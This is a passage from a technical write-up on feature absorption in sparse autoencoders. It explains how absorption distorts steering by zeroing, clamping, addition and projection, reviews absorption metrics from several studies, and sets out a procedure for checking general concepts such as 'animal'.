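| Clamp the parent latent to 3 | $3p$ | $4p + c$ | $3p + c$ |
| Add $2d_p$ only where the parent latent fires | $3p$ | $p + c$ | $3p + c$ |
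| Project out $p$ | $0$ | $c$ | $c$ |

Adding the parent latent's decoder direction strengthens the parent equally on both inputs, as it would without absorption. Adding the child latent's decoder direction strengthens the parent as well as the child, whereas without absorption it should not change the parent's strength.

Zeroing the parent latent removes the parent concept where it occurs alone but does nothing where parent and child occur together. Zeroing "animal" to keep animals out of the output would leave the concept intact in every text about dogs. Zeroing the child latent removes both "dog" and "animal", when it should remove only "dog". Chanin and colleagues saw this in Gemma 2 2B, where zeroing the latent for "short" damaged the model's knowledge of the word's first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. The post *looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes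 using this effect to detect absorption. If one latent has absorbed a second concept, zeroing it should disturb two latents in an SAE placed slightly later in the model, while zeroing the second concept's own latent should disturb only one.

Clamping the parent latent to 3 gives the intended $3p$ when the parent occurs alone, but $4p + c$ on the joint input. The parent latent doesn't fire on the joint input, so the clamp adds $3p$ to an activation that already contains $p$ from the child latent. Conditional steering acts only where the latent fires, so it skips the joint input. Projection works on both inputs because it uses the activation's component along the parent's direction instead of relying on the latent.

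If an SAE's decoder directions have a fixed length, only one row of the table changes. The child latent's decoder direction is then $(p + c)/\sqrt 2$, so adding twice that vector adds $1.41p + 1.41c$. Zeroing the child latent has the same result as before because the latent fires 1.41 times as strongly, which offsets the shorter vector.

### Half-strength absorption

At $\delta = 0.5$ the child latent's decoder direction is $c + 0.5p$, and on the joint input the parent latent fires at 0.5 and the child latent at 1. The same derivation now gives:

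| Operation | Parent alone, $p$ | Joint input, $p + c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add $2d_p$ | $3p$ | $3p + c$ |
| Add $2d_c$ | $2p + 2c$ | $2p + 3c$ |
| Zero the parent latent | $0$ | $0.5p + c$ |
| Zero the child latent | $p$ | $0.5p$ |
| Clamp the parent latent to 3 | $3p$ | $3.5p + c$ |
| Add $2d_p$ only where the parent latent fires | $3p$ | $3p + c$ |
| Project out $p$ | $0$ | $c$ |

Most of the errors halve, but the error in conditional addition disappears. Conditional addition depends only on whether the latent fires, so it has its full effect at an activation of 0.5 and none at zero. A JumpReLU SAE can lose this advantage, because its latents output zero until they pass a threshold. If the parent latent's threshold were 0.6, the joint input would not activate it, and conditional addition would again have no effect on the child.

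Of the two partially absorbed SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained, one shows more absorption than this example and the other shows less. When the parent and child features were both present and the parent had strength 1, the SAEs' parent latents fired at 0.22 and 0.67 respectively. Zeroing those latents would therefore leave 78 and 33 per cent of the parent in place.

### Why removal suffers more than promotion

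Every operation on the parent latent in these tables has the form

$$a' = a + g(f_p)\,d_p$$

where $g(f_p)$ is the amount of the decoder direction that the operation adds when the latent's activation is $f_p$. For plain addition, $g$ is a constant $\alpha$. For clamping to a value $v$ it is $v - f_p$, and zeroing is the case $v = 0$. On joint inputs, absorption lowers $f_p$ from 1 to $1 - \delta$, so the operation adds too much or too little by

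$$g(1 - \delta) - g(1)$$

This error is 0 for addition. For clamping it is $\delta$, whatever the target value.

A fixed error matters more when the intended change is small. Under full absorption, clamping to 10 should add $9p$ to a joint input but adds $10p$, an excess of 11 per cent. Clamping to 3 should add $2p$ but adds $3p$, an excess of 50 per cent. Clamping to zero should subtract $p$ but subtracts nothing. Clamping a latent to a high value is therefore nearly as robust as adding its direction, and most of the harm from absorption occurs when the target is near zero.

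Even a moderate excess makes steering uneven across contexts. Suppose each unit of $p$ raises the logits of all animal words by 1. Clamping to 3 then multiplies the odds of an animal word by $e^2$ (about 7) in texts about an animal that activates the parent latent, and by $e^3$ (about 20) in texts about dogs.

Some researchers remove a latent's contribution by setting it to its average activation rather than to zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, write this edit as $(r - f_i)\,d_i$, with $r$ a fixed reference value. If the latent is absorbed, the edit can strengthen the concept it was meant to remove. In the toy experiment the parent was present alone in 20 per cent of inputs and together with the child in 5 per cent, so under full absorption the parent latent's average activation is 0.20. Setting the latent to this value weakens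 the parent from $p$ to $0.2p$ when it appears alone, but changes $p + c$ to $1.2p + c$ on every input that contains both. This result, too, is derived from the toy solution.

Absorption can also make the mean activation a poor basis for choosing a steering strength. Over the inputs that contain the parent, the fully absorbed latent's mean activation is 0.8, compared with 1 without absorption, so a strength based on the mean is a fifth too low. The latent's maximum activation stays at 1, so it is a better basis.

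Papers use "steering" for several of these operations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) defines feature steering as clamping a latent's activation, while *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for adding a multiple of the decoder direction. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) distinguishes addition, projection and replacement with an observed value, and measures how far steering pushes feature values beyond their natural range. That range is easier to exceed when the latent is absorbed. In the toy model, the parent's strength never naturally exceeds 1, and the clamp that should raise it to 3 raises it to 4. A reported success with one operation is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same latent.

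### Two premises behind the asymmetry

The contrast between adding and removing holds only if zeroing a silent latent has no effect and the absorbed latent's decoder direction still represents the parent.

The first claim follows from the formula as long as the intervention adds back the SAE's reconstruction error. Guo and colleagues write the zeroing edit for a whole text as a sum over token positions, with each term proportional to the latent's activation at that position. The edit therefore has no effect on the text as a whole only if the latent is inactive at every position. A latent that is inactive on the token "dog" may still fire on "pet" or "paw" a few words later, and zeroing it changes the model's activations there.

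Their analysis also connects adding and zeroing on a single input. Let $\nabla F$ be the gradient of some model output $F$, such as the log-probability of an answer, with respect to the activation. For small changes at one position, the effects are approximately

$$\text{adding } \alpha d_i:\ \ \alpha\, d_i \cdot \nabla F \qquad\qquad \text{zeroing latent } i:\ -f_i\, d_i \cdot \nabla F$$

The expressions for the effects of adding and zeroing a latent both contain the factor $d_i \cdot \nabla F$, the model's sensitivity to the decoder direction. If adding has an effect at a position where zeroing has none, the likely reason is that the latent's activation $f_i$ is zero there.

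Zeroing a latent can also have little or no effect when the latent fires. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Guo and colleagues ranked latents with a method based on their activations. Zeroing the top-ranked latent barely changed this probability, while zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the first edit was four times as large. They chose this example after the main analysis, but their wider results agree with it. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, when zeroing had an effect, gradients predicted its direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, while a linear probe did so in 17 to 35 per cent. A failed removal is therefore a reason to check the latent's activation on that input, but does not by itself establish absorption.

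The closest experimental test of the asymmetry involves latents that are silent for a reason other than absorption. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to represent 32 artificial features in 8 dimensions, then trained TopK SAEs on its activations. The network represented 22 of the features well. It represented some pairs of features in opposite directions, and the SAE used a single latent for each pair. For example, latent 78 fired on every sample of feature 1 and on no sample of feature 8, whose direction was almost exactly the negative of the latent's decoder direction.

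Bal then zeroed the latent on inputs with only feature 8, and forced it to a negative value on inputs without feature 8. Zeroing had no effect, but forcing the latent raised feature 8 in the network's output by 310 times the average change in the other features. A latent can therefore work very well for adding a feature even if zeroing it doesn't remove the feature. The five such pairs in two SAEs had ratios between 143 and 310, while the median over all well-matched features in the better SAE was about 38.

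These latents are silent because an SAE's activations cannot be negative, and no hierarchy is involved. Steering with them also requires a negative coefficient, whereas an absorbed parent latent needs a positive one. The evidence consists of five pairs from one training run per SAE, with features tested in isolation. It confirms that a latent can steer a feature it never fires on, but does not measure absorption. Bal's first attempt on a real model is too small to add much. Of 83 concepts in GPT-2 small, only seven had a latent that passed a loose similarity threshold, and one of those seven latents never fired on its concept.

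The second claim, that the decoder direction still represents the parent, holds exactly in the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues. It is less certain in a language model, where feature hedging can skew that direction. Adding an "animal" latent would then steer the model more towards animals that have no latent of their own.

### Removing a concept without relying on its latent

Subtracting a fixed multiple of a latent's decoder direction works even when the latent is silent. Adding $-d_p$ turns $p$ into $0$ and $p + c$ into $c$ at any degree of absorption. Danilov and colleagues prefer this kind of intervention because zeroing one latent leaves any other latents that carry the same concept intact, whereas addition still works despite splitting or redundancy. In their study of how Gemma 3 4B represents the assistant and its role-played personas, they steered each latent by plus or minus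 twice its peak activation at every token.

The drawback of fixed subtraction is that it also changes inputs without the parent. Adding $-d_p$ to these inputs leaves $-p$, a value that never occurs naturally in the toy model. Danilov and colleagues used a strength of twice the peak activation, at which subtraction leaves $-2p$ on these inputs and $-p$ where the parent was present. They chose strong coefficients to make the effects easy to recognise, which suits a study of what latents do better than a deployed system.

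Conditional steering avoids this harm by leaving unrelated texts alone. Researchers have used it for unlearning, or making a model lose a particular kind of knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that selects latents that fire often on biology texts the model should forget and rarely on those it should retain, then intervenes only where such a latent is active. If the latent doesn't fire on one dangerous topic because a more specific latent has absorbed the general direction, the method doesn't intervene on that topic. The average result over the whole forget set could still be good. In the toy model, zeroing the fully absorbed parent latent removes the parent from 80 per cent of the inputs that contain it, and all the failures occur on inputs with the same child.

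Projection avoids both problems in the toy model. It removes $p$ wherever it occurs and leaves other inputs unchanged, because $p$ is known exactly and nothing else lies along it. Real activations are less orderly, and *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports that projecting out a direction at a model's last layer can have too little effect or make the output collapse. The direction that best detected the concept was also the least effective one to remove. The projection row in the tables therefore shows the best case for a well-chosen direction, whereas zeroing fails at $\delta = 1$ however well the latent's direction is chosen.

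### When adding fails too

Adding is robust only if the SAE has a parent latent and the user has found it. After a clean feature split, the SAE has only child latents, with decoder directions such as $p + c_1$ and $p + c_2$. Adding $p + c_1$ strengthens the parent but also favours the child $c_1$. Suppose again that each unit of $p$ raises the logits of all animal words by 1, and each unit of $c_1$ raises only the logit of "dog" by 1. Adding $2(p + c_1)$ then raises the logit of "cat" by 2 and that of "dog" by 4. Both animals become more likely, but the odds of "dog" over "cat" grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. This violates the criterion that steering a general concept should preserve the relative odds of its children.

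The same thing happens when a parent latent exists but the user picks an absorbing latent by mistake, which is easy to do when selecting latents from a few examples. On a text about dogs, the absorbing latent carries "animal", so a search for the latent with the largest effect on the animal category will find it. Adding it then appears to work on similar texts. In the table, adding either $2d_c$ or $2d_p$ gives the parent a strength of 3 on both inputs, so only the child's strength reveals the mistake.

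The mistake can be worse in a language model, because the parent's share of an absorbing latent can be far smaller. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, so adding its decoder direction at length 10 adds 1.2 units along the probe's direction and 9.9 units of everything else the latent represents. The output would very probably show the effect of "short" long before it showed a general preference for words starting with S.

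### What HiPACE can show about parent and child directions

Zhang and colleagues steered a language model with both parent and child directions and measured the effect on the parent category. They use "absorption" to mean the collapse of specific latents into a general one, which is almost the reverse of the loss in the tables above. Their threshold for this collapse is $\lambda_c = \alpha^2 k/(k - 1)$, which is 0.33 when $\alpha = 0.5$ and $k = 4$ children are present. At a penalty of 0.4 per latent, four child latents have a total penalty of 1.6. A single shared latent has a lower total of 1.4, made up of a penalty of 0.4 and a reconstruction error of 1.0. With only two children present, the child latents have the lower total, at 0.8 compared with 0.9.

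This kind of collapse would do little harm to steering a general concept. An input with $k$ children is $kv + \alpha\sum_i r_i$, where $v$ is the family's shared direction and $r_i$ is child $i$'s own. If the SAE has only the shared latent, that latent fires at $k$, and everything specific to the children ends up in the reconstruction error. Zeroing the latent while keeping the error term leaves $\alpha\sum_i r_i$, which removes the general concept but preserves the distinctions between children. Adding and clamping also work, but the user can no longer steer "dog" or "cat" separately. A result about when this collapse occurs therefore doesn't show how often a general latent fails to fire.

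Zhang and colleagues first checked the threshold on artificial data. In all 30 settings, the penalty at which the shared latent began to give a lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more children was within 5.3 per cent of the formula's value. This check compared two calculated losses, so it confirms the algebra but does not show what training does. TopK SAEs trained on similar data switched within one step of the predicted sparsity limit in 12 of 16 settings. The four exceptions were all families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for individual children.

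The next experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and WordNet families such as a noun category and its members. For each family, it measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched the parent than, on average, the children. If the theory holds, this gap should be larger in families with a low threshold. After controlling for family size, the correlation between threshold and gap was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11 in the 50 families used to develop the measure. On new families, with the measure fixed in advance, it was −0.61 and −0.91. Randomly assembled families did not reproduce these values.

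The replication is respectable, but Zhang and colleagues developed its measure only after a different, preregistered test had failed. That test was based on how often a family's words shared the same most active latent. The threshold was a correlation of −0.6 or lower, and the result was +0.41, which they traced largely to family size. The connection to the theory is also loose, because the formula uses the number of children present in one input, while the test uses the number that WordNet lists. A single word such as "dog" usually involves only one child, and with one child the formula never favours the shared latent.

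The steering experiment took place at layer 6. It measured the change in the logit margin of the correct parent category, with the median over cases shown here:

| Intervention | Median change in logit margin |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Add a random orthogonal direction | −0.0009 |
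| Remove the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The random directions had almost no effect, so the family's directions carry information about the category. These directions have only a small effect, however, since a change of 0.0523 in a logit margin raises the odds by about 5 per cent.

The equal effects of the parent and child directions match the second row of the tables above, where adding an absorbing latent's direction also strengthens the parent. But they would also occur without absorption, because a child's representation includes what it shares with its family. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, with $\alpha = 0.5$, a unit-length child direction has a component of 0.89 along the shared direction, whatever the SAE has learned. The medians agree to four decimal places, which may mean that the two directions were nearly the same vector in many families. Zhang and colleagues accordingly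 attribute the effect to the family as a whole, and note that separating parent from child would require making their directions orthogonal.

The figure for removal is about a sixth as large as the one for addition. This difference is poor evidence for the asymmetry in the toy model, despite the resemblance. The experiment edited directions in the model's activations and did not zero latents, so a silent latent cannot explain the difference. Removal is also limited by how much of a direction the activation contains, while the experimenter chooses how much to add. The experiment does support caution in selecting latents, because either a parent direction or a child direction can raise the parent category's logits. A test to distinguish them would have to measure the siblings as well.

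## How to check whether a concept's latent is absorbed

Checking for absorption requires a list of inputs that contain the concept, compiled without using the SAE. The latent's top-activating examples can't serve as this list because they omit the inputs on which it doesn't activate. Chanin and colleagues therefore used labelled examples to train a probe on the model's activations. They then found the concept's main latents, listed the inputs that the probe classifies correctly but on which those latents don't activate, and looked for the latent that represents the concept on those inputs.

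### Finding the inputs that the latents miss

In the first-letter experiments, each prompt gave Gemma 2 2B a few example words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. Chanin and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter on the activations at the new word's token. They used 80 per cent of the tokens for training and ran all later tests on the other 20 per cent. The probe shows whether the concept can be read from the activations. If it can't, a latent's failure to activate is not evidence of absorption.

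The simplest way to find the main latent is to take the one whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe. For most letters, one or two latents clearly stood out. If a concept has split cleanly into several latents, k-sparse probing can find them. It trains a probe on the activations of all the latents with a penalty on its weights, keeps the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and trains an ordinary probe on those alone.

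Chanin and colleagues raised $k$ one step at a time and measured F1. For the letter L in one layer 0 SAE, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, because the second latent covered capital L. Each further latent added less than 0.01. They counted a latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03, and reported that any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. Without this step, a clean split looks like absorption, because every token with a capital L would count as a miss if the lowercase latent were the only main latent.

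The misses are the inputs that the probe classifies correctly and on which none of the main latents fires. They have to be counted separately from false alarms because F1 combines the two. A latent can have an F1 of 0.81 if it never fires wrongly but misses about a third of the concept's inputs, or if it misses none but is wrong about a third of the times it fires. Zeroing the latent would leave the concept in place on about a third of its inputs in the first case, but would remove it everywhere in the second.

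Sparsity affects which of these errors is more common. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, first-letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. None matched the probe's F1 score.

### The case of "short"

A latent can miss a concept because its threshold is too high for a weak signal, because the concept lies in the reconstruction error, or because another latent represents it. Chanin and colleagues examined one miss in detail, in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 (F1 0.81), the "starts with S" latent from the opening section, does not fire on the word "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead, and its dashboard shows variants of a single word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

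The next step is to measure how much of the S direction each latent writes. If $\hat p$ is the probe's direction scaled to length one, latent $i$ contributes

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot \hat p)$$

Latent 1085 has about a fifth of latent 6510's cosine similarity with the probe but fires about five times as strongly, so their contributions are about equal.

This does not yet prove that the model uses what latent 1085 writes. To find out, Chanin and colleagues zeroed one latent at a time, kept the reconstruction error, and measured the change in

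$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g[y]$ is the logit of the correct letter and the sum runs over the 25 wrong ones. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, which divides the odds of S against a typical other letter by about 400. No other latent had an effect above 0.5.

Latent 1085 also writes everything else the model associates with the word "short", and some of that might have caused the ablation's large effect on spelling. To test this, the ablation was repeated with the probe's direction projected out of the latent's decoder direction, so that the S component stayed in the activation, and the large effect disappeared. The probe and decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.12, so the S component makes up only 1.4 per cent of the decoder direction's squared length, yet it accounts for almost all of the latent's effect on spelling.

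### The absorption rate

To count such cases across hundreds of SAEs, Chanin and colleagues turned the steps into a metric. For each missed token, they estimated every latent's ablation effect with integrated gradients, which approximates the effect of zeroing from gradients and avoids a separate run of the model for each latent. A miss counts as absorption if the latent whose removal hurts the correct answer most meets two conditions. Its cosine similarity with the probe must exceed 0.025, and its effect must be at least 1.0 larger than that of the second-ranked latent. Then

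$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

If a letter had more than 200 misses, they estimated the number of absorptions from a random sample of 200.

The absorption rate is a share of all the tokens the probe gets right, including those on which the main latents work well, so it is not the share of misses that absorption explains. Suppose the probe gets 1,000 tokens right, the main latents fire on 900 of them, and 40 of the 100 misses meet both conditions. The absorption rate is then 4 per cent, but the latents miss 10 per cent of the tokens, and anyone planning to zero those latents needs the second figure.

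Chanin and colleagues chose both thresholds by inspecting cases, and expect similar results for any similarity threshold between 0 and 0.05 and any lead in ablation effect between 0.5 and 3.0. The similarity threshold is a weak filter on its own. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.02, so roughly one random latent in nine would pass. The threshold is meant to discard obviously unrelated latents with little computation. The absorbing latents that the metric found mostly had similarities of 0.05 to 0.15. The required lead in ablation effect does the most to rule out accidental matches.

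The rate is probably too low. If two latents share the absorbed direction equally, neither has the required lead, and if the main latent fires even weakly, the token isn't listed as a miss. Both of the partially absorbed toy SAEs described earlier would score zero on inputs with parent and child at full strength. Chanin and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to prove that absorption exists, and a conservative count is better for that purpose.

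The metric also stops working in later layers. Around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention moves information about the first letter from the word's token to the position where the model will answer. Beyond that layer, zeroing a latent at the word's token has little effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything. Chanin and colleagues therefore report rates only for layers 0 to 17, but believe that absorption continues in later layers.

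Within that range, the rate rises as SAEs become wider and as L0 falls. It shows no clear pattern by layer. It varies widely between letters in the same SAE, so an SAE's average rate is a poor guide to any one concept. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in the SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

### Measuring absorption by projection

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) inspected cases by hand and found that the original metric missed many instances of absorption. In some SAEs, most absorption was partial, shared among several latents, or both. *SAEBench*, their suite of eight tests for SAEs, therefore replaces the ablation step with each latent's contribution, $f_i\,(d_i \cdot \hat p)$.

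They find the main latents by k-sparse probing as before. Let $M$ be the sum of the main latents' contributions and $A$ the sum of the absorbing latents' contributions. The score for an input is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

if the probe classifies the input correctly and $M$ is smaller than $a \cdot \hat p$, the amount of the probe direction in the model's activation. If the main latents already account for all of it, the score is 0. The final figure is the average over all inputs that the probe gets right. The published charts show one minus this figure, so a high value there means little absorption.

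In the toy model, on an input with both parent and child, the parent latent contributes $1 - \delta$ and the child latent $\delta$, so the score is $\delta$. The score is about 0.78 and 0.33 for the two partially absorbed SAEs, which is also the share of the parent that remains after the parent latent is zeroed. This makes the score more useful for steering than a count of complete failures. The measure also works at every layer and doesn't need a prompt that makes the model state the concept.

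Without ablation, the score cannot show that the model uses what the absorbing latents write. The score also depends heavily on which latents count as absorbing. The definition sets a minimum cosine similarity with the probe, a minimum share of the activation's projection, and a maximum number of absorbing latents. Karvonen and colleagues list these settings as −1, 0 and the size of the whole dictionary. A cosine similarity is never below −1, so none of the three limits excludes anything, and every active latent outside the main group counts if its contribution is positive.

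The score can be well above zero even when no latent has absorbed the concept. Suppose the activation's projection on the probe is 5 and the main latent contributes 4. Thirty unrelated latents contribute 0.1 each and twenty contribute −0.1 each, for a net contribution of 1. The score leaves out the negative contributions, so it is 3/(3 + 4), or about 0.43. Real overlaps may be smaller, but their sum grows with the number of active latents. The score therefore needs a baseline, such as the same calculation with a random direction in place of the probe.

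The score also leaves out the reconstruction error, because $A + M$ covers only the SAE's output. If the main latents contribute 1, the other latents 1, and the error term 8, the score is 0.5, even though four fifths of the concept lies outside the SAE and editing its latents can't remove that part.

Chanin and colleagues had described a similar substitution in an appendix. It sets a minimum share that an absorbing latent must supply and a maximum share that the main latents may supply. They recommend this looser version for estimating how much absorption an SAE has overall, and the strict version, which requires the main latents to be inactive, for judging whether a latent is a reliable classifier. For steering, the choice depends on the operation, because conditional addition fails only if the latent is inactive, while zeroing becomes less effective even when the latent is just weakly active.

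Karvonen and colleagues applied their measure to more than 200 SAEs they had trained, with L0 between 20 and 1,000. Absorption fell as L0 rose. It grew with width in every design they tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. All widths received the same amount of training data, so the widest SAEs may have needed more. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption kept growing with width up to a million latents, for both Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160m and attributed the difference to the small model's poorer handling of concepts such as spelling.

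### Where the two measures disagree

Both measures come from work on first letters, and they can give different results for other kinds of concept. *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, an unreviewed 2026 blog post by kubadvorak, applied an ablation test and a projection test to the concept of whether a token is capitalised. The projection test checked whether one latent outside the main group dominated the others by a factor of three, which was true of 12 per cent of 130 tokens, compared with 3 per cent for a random direction. The ablation test found no absorption in any of the 727 candidate tokens in Gemma 2 2B or the 273 in Gemma 2 9B.

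An ablation test can give zero simply because the model lacks the concept or the test isn't working, and the post rules out both. The 9B model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91 per cent of the time, so it had the concept. At the same layer and L0, the test found absorption on 4.5 per cent of tokens in the spelling task, so the test was working. When kubadvorak made the spelling task harder, until the model was right only about 90 per cent of the time, the test still found absorption on 1.7 to 3.5 per cent of tokens.

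The proposed explanation is that an SAE with 16,000 latents spreads a common property such as capitalisation over several latents. One of them may stand out slightly in its projection without being the latent that the model relies on. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Twelve per cent is only about 16 of 130 tokens, compared with about four expected by chance. Only one property had enough data, as all-caps words and common suffixes had between 9 and 33 tokens each.

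The post's projection test also differs from the one Karvonen and colleagues define, which adds up fractions over any number of latents and doesn't look for a dominant one. The post therefore doesn't measure how much the fractional score overstates absorption. With its permissive settings, that score could overstate it more than the post's test does.

The absorption rate measured by ablation depends partly on how well the prompt brings out the concept. As the model's accuracy at naming first letters rose from 53 to 97 per cent, the ablation-based rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030, while the projection-based rate stayed near 0.60. Comparing the ablation-based rates of two concepts can therefore be unfair if the model is less accurate on one of the tasks.

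Part of this dispute doesn't matter for zeroing a latent, because zeroing a latent that is inactive on a token has no effect there, whether one other latent has absorbed the concept or ten latents share it. But the measures also give conflicting results about the cause of a miss, which matters for choosing a repair. A single absorbing latent can be added to the set of latents to edit, while a concept spread thinly over many is easier to edit with a dense direction.

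### Checks that do not need labels

Labeling takes the most work in this procedure, so a check that needs no labels would be valuable. One possible check uses only the SAE's weights. In the toy model with full absorption, the parent and child latents have decoder directions $p$ and $p + c$ (up to length), with a cosine similarity of 0.71, and encoder directions $p - c$ and $c$, with a similarity of −0.71. A search for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions but opposed encoder directions would find this pair. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry might help to detect absorption, but warn that it can have other causes.

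Ordinary overlap between features is one such cause. The two features in the opening section have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and their best encoder directions have a similarity of −0.6, even though nothing has been absorbed. An SAE that has fully absorbed "animal" into "dog" has the same weights as a correct SAE for a model with two overlapping features, "dog" and "animal other than a dog". Telling these cases apart requires evidence that the model treats dogs as animals, which a probe or an ablation can provide.

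The method with a second SAE, described earlier, looks for such evidence in the model's later activations by searching for pairs of latents that have similar effects there but never fire on the same token. A trial with pairs of Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B did not succeed. Some of the latent pairs it found had no apparent connection, and others did fire together on a suitable prompt. Latents for single tokens also caused false positives. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" fire on different tokens and have similar effects, but neither name is a general concept that the other has absorbed. The scores did not separate into two groups, and plausible cases of absorption appeared at both ends of the range. The method also cannot work if the second SAE has absorbed the same concept.

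Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, take a more formal approach to comparing two SAEs. They define the absorbed energy fraction

$$\varphi = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h^2\,\mathbf 1_S]}{\mathbb{E}[h^2]}$$

where $h$ is the general latent's activation in an SAE without absorption and $\mathbf 1_S$ is 1 on inputs that contain the specific concept and 0 elsewhere. It is the share of the general latent's squared activation that moves to the absorbing latent in the other SAE. In the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, $\varphi$ is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, the same as the share of parent inputs on which the parent latent is silent. The two come apart when strengths differ. If the parent were twice as strong whenever the child was present, $\varphi$ would be 0.5, while the share of silent inputs would still be 0.2. A few strongly affected inputs can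 therefore dominate it.

To estimate such fractions, Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport, which assigns the squared activation of one SAE's latents to another's at the lowest total cost, where the cost is low for latents that fire on the same inputs. They prove that the assigned fraction approaches $\varphi$ in an idealised case with two latents in each SAE, where the general and specific features keep a fixed ratio of strengths whenever both are present. In a full dictionary, some of that activation could instead be assigned to any of thousands of other latents. Even in the two-latent case, using a cost based on effects on the model's output can reverse the result.

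Clean splitting also produces fractional assignments, so a fraction alone does not identify absorption. The experiments compare SAEs trained from different random starts but do not measure absorption in any of them. So far, $\varphi$ is a precise definition without a practical test, and using it requires a second SAE in which the general latent is intact.

### From first letters to animals

It is reasonable to expect absorption in semantic hierarchies too, because the incentive for it doesn't depend on spelling. Karvonen and colleagues give India and Asia, pig and mammal, and red and colour as pairs with the same incentive. How much to expect is uncertain, because the measured rates come almost entirely from letters. Kubadvorak found that absorption of last letters follows a curve similar to that of first letters, whose rate fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at 445. But last letters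 are a concept very similar to first letters, and capitalisation behaved differently. Zhang and colleagues' WordNet experiments use semantic families, but they concern the loss of specific latents.

Applying the procedure to "animal" raises problems that don't arise with letters. The most serious is that the probe may not recognise every kind of animal. A probe trained mostly on mammals may fail on sharks, and since the list of misses contains only inputs that the probe gets right, it would then omit sharks even if absorption were complete for them. The training examples should cover the kinds of animal evenly, and a better test is to leave some kinds out of training and see whether the probe still recognises them. The negative examples should include close relatives such as plants, so that the probe doesn't learn "living thing" instead.

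A second difficulty is that the model may represent a general concept at several positions. The first letter belongs to one token, but in a text about a dog, the model may represent "animal" at "dog", at a later "it" and at the end of the sentence. The check should cover every position that the steering will edit. An ablation test also needs a prompt that the model can complete with a single token, such as "A dog is a kind of". In the first-letter task, the absorption rate measured by ablation was lower when the model answered less accurately, so testing with a prompt that the model often gets wrong may understate absorption.

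Overlap between the directions of related concepts may also inflate the projection score. In the middle layers, the direction that distinguishes dogs from other animals isn't necessarily orthogonal to the "animal" direction. Suppose the "animal" latent fires at full strength and contributes 1 to the activation's projection onto the probe, while a "dog" latent that has absorbed nothing overlaps slightly with the probe and contributes 0.2. The projection is then 1.2, and the score is 0.2/1.2, or 0.17. A score of that size for a semantic concept may reflect only this overlap. If the main latent also doesn't fire on the child concept, absorption is a much better explanation.

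Concept hierarchies have several levels. A "mammal" latent could absorb "animal" for every mammal, leaving the "animal" latent to fire on other animals, such as birds, fish and insects. The "animal" latent would then miss a whole category, whereas the letter latents miss scattered individual words. Grouping the misses by subcategory would reveal this difference, but an average miss rate would not.

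### What to record

An edit's average effect can be a poor predictor of its effect on a single word, as an experiment by Chanin and colleagues shows. They tried to change the first letter Gemma 2 2B gives for a word by zeroing the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual activation. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the edit worked well on average, but it completely changed the answer for some tokens and had no effect on others.

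The most useful record is therefore a table with one row per child. The figures below are invented to show how to read such a table.

| Child | Inputs the probe gets right | Share on which a main latent fires | Main latents' share of the projection | Other latent carrying the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 120 | 0.98 | 0.95 | none |
| shark | 60 | 0.95 | 0.50 | "shark" latent |
| dog | 150 | 0.03 | 0.02 | "dog" latent |

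Zeroing the "animal" latent should remove the concept for cats, about half of it for sharks, and almost none of it for dogs. The third column alone would not have shown the problem with sharks, because the latent nearly always fires on them.

Each child needs enough examples. If the main latents fire on all 20 of a child's inputs, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). With no misses in 60 inputs, the limit falls to 5 per cent. The record should also include the probe's recall for each child, because if recall is low, the other columns describe only the easier inputs.

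For each absorbing latent, the record should give its number, its cosine similarity with the probe, its typical activation on the child, and its ablation effect with and without the probe direction. The record should also include the SAE's layer, width and L0, because another SAE for the same model may show absorption for different children.

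## How to choose and combine latents for a general concept

Steering "animal" can fail if we pick a latent whose top-activating texts are about animals and add its decoder direction, as most people would. The latent may detect animals without making the model write about them, or it may be only one of several latents that share the concept. Absorption can also make a latent for one kind of animal look like a good choice.

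### Detecting a concept and producing it

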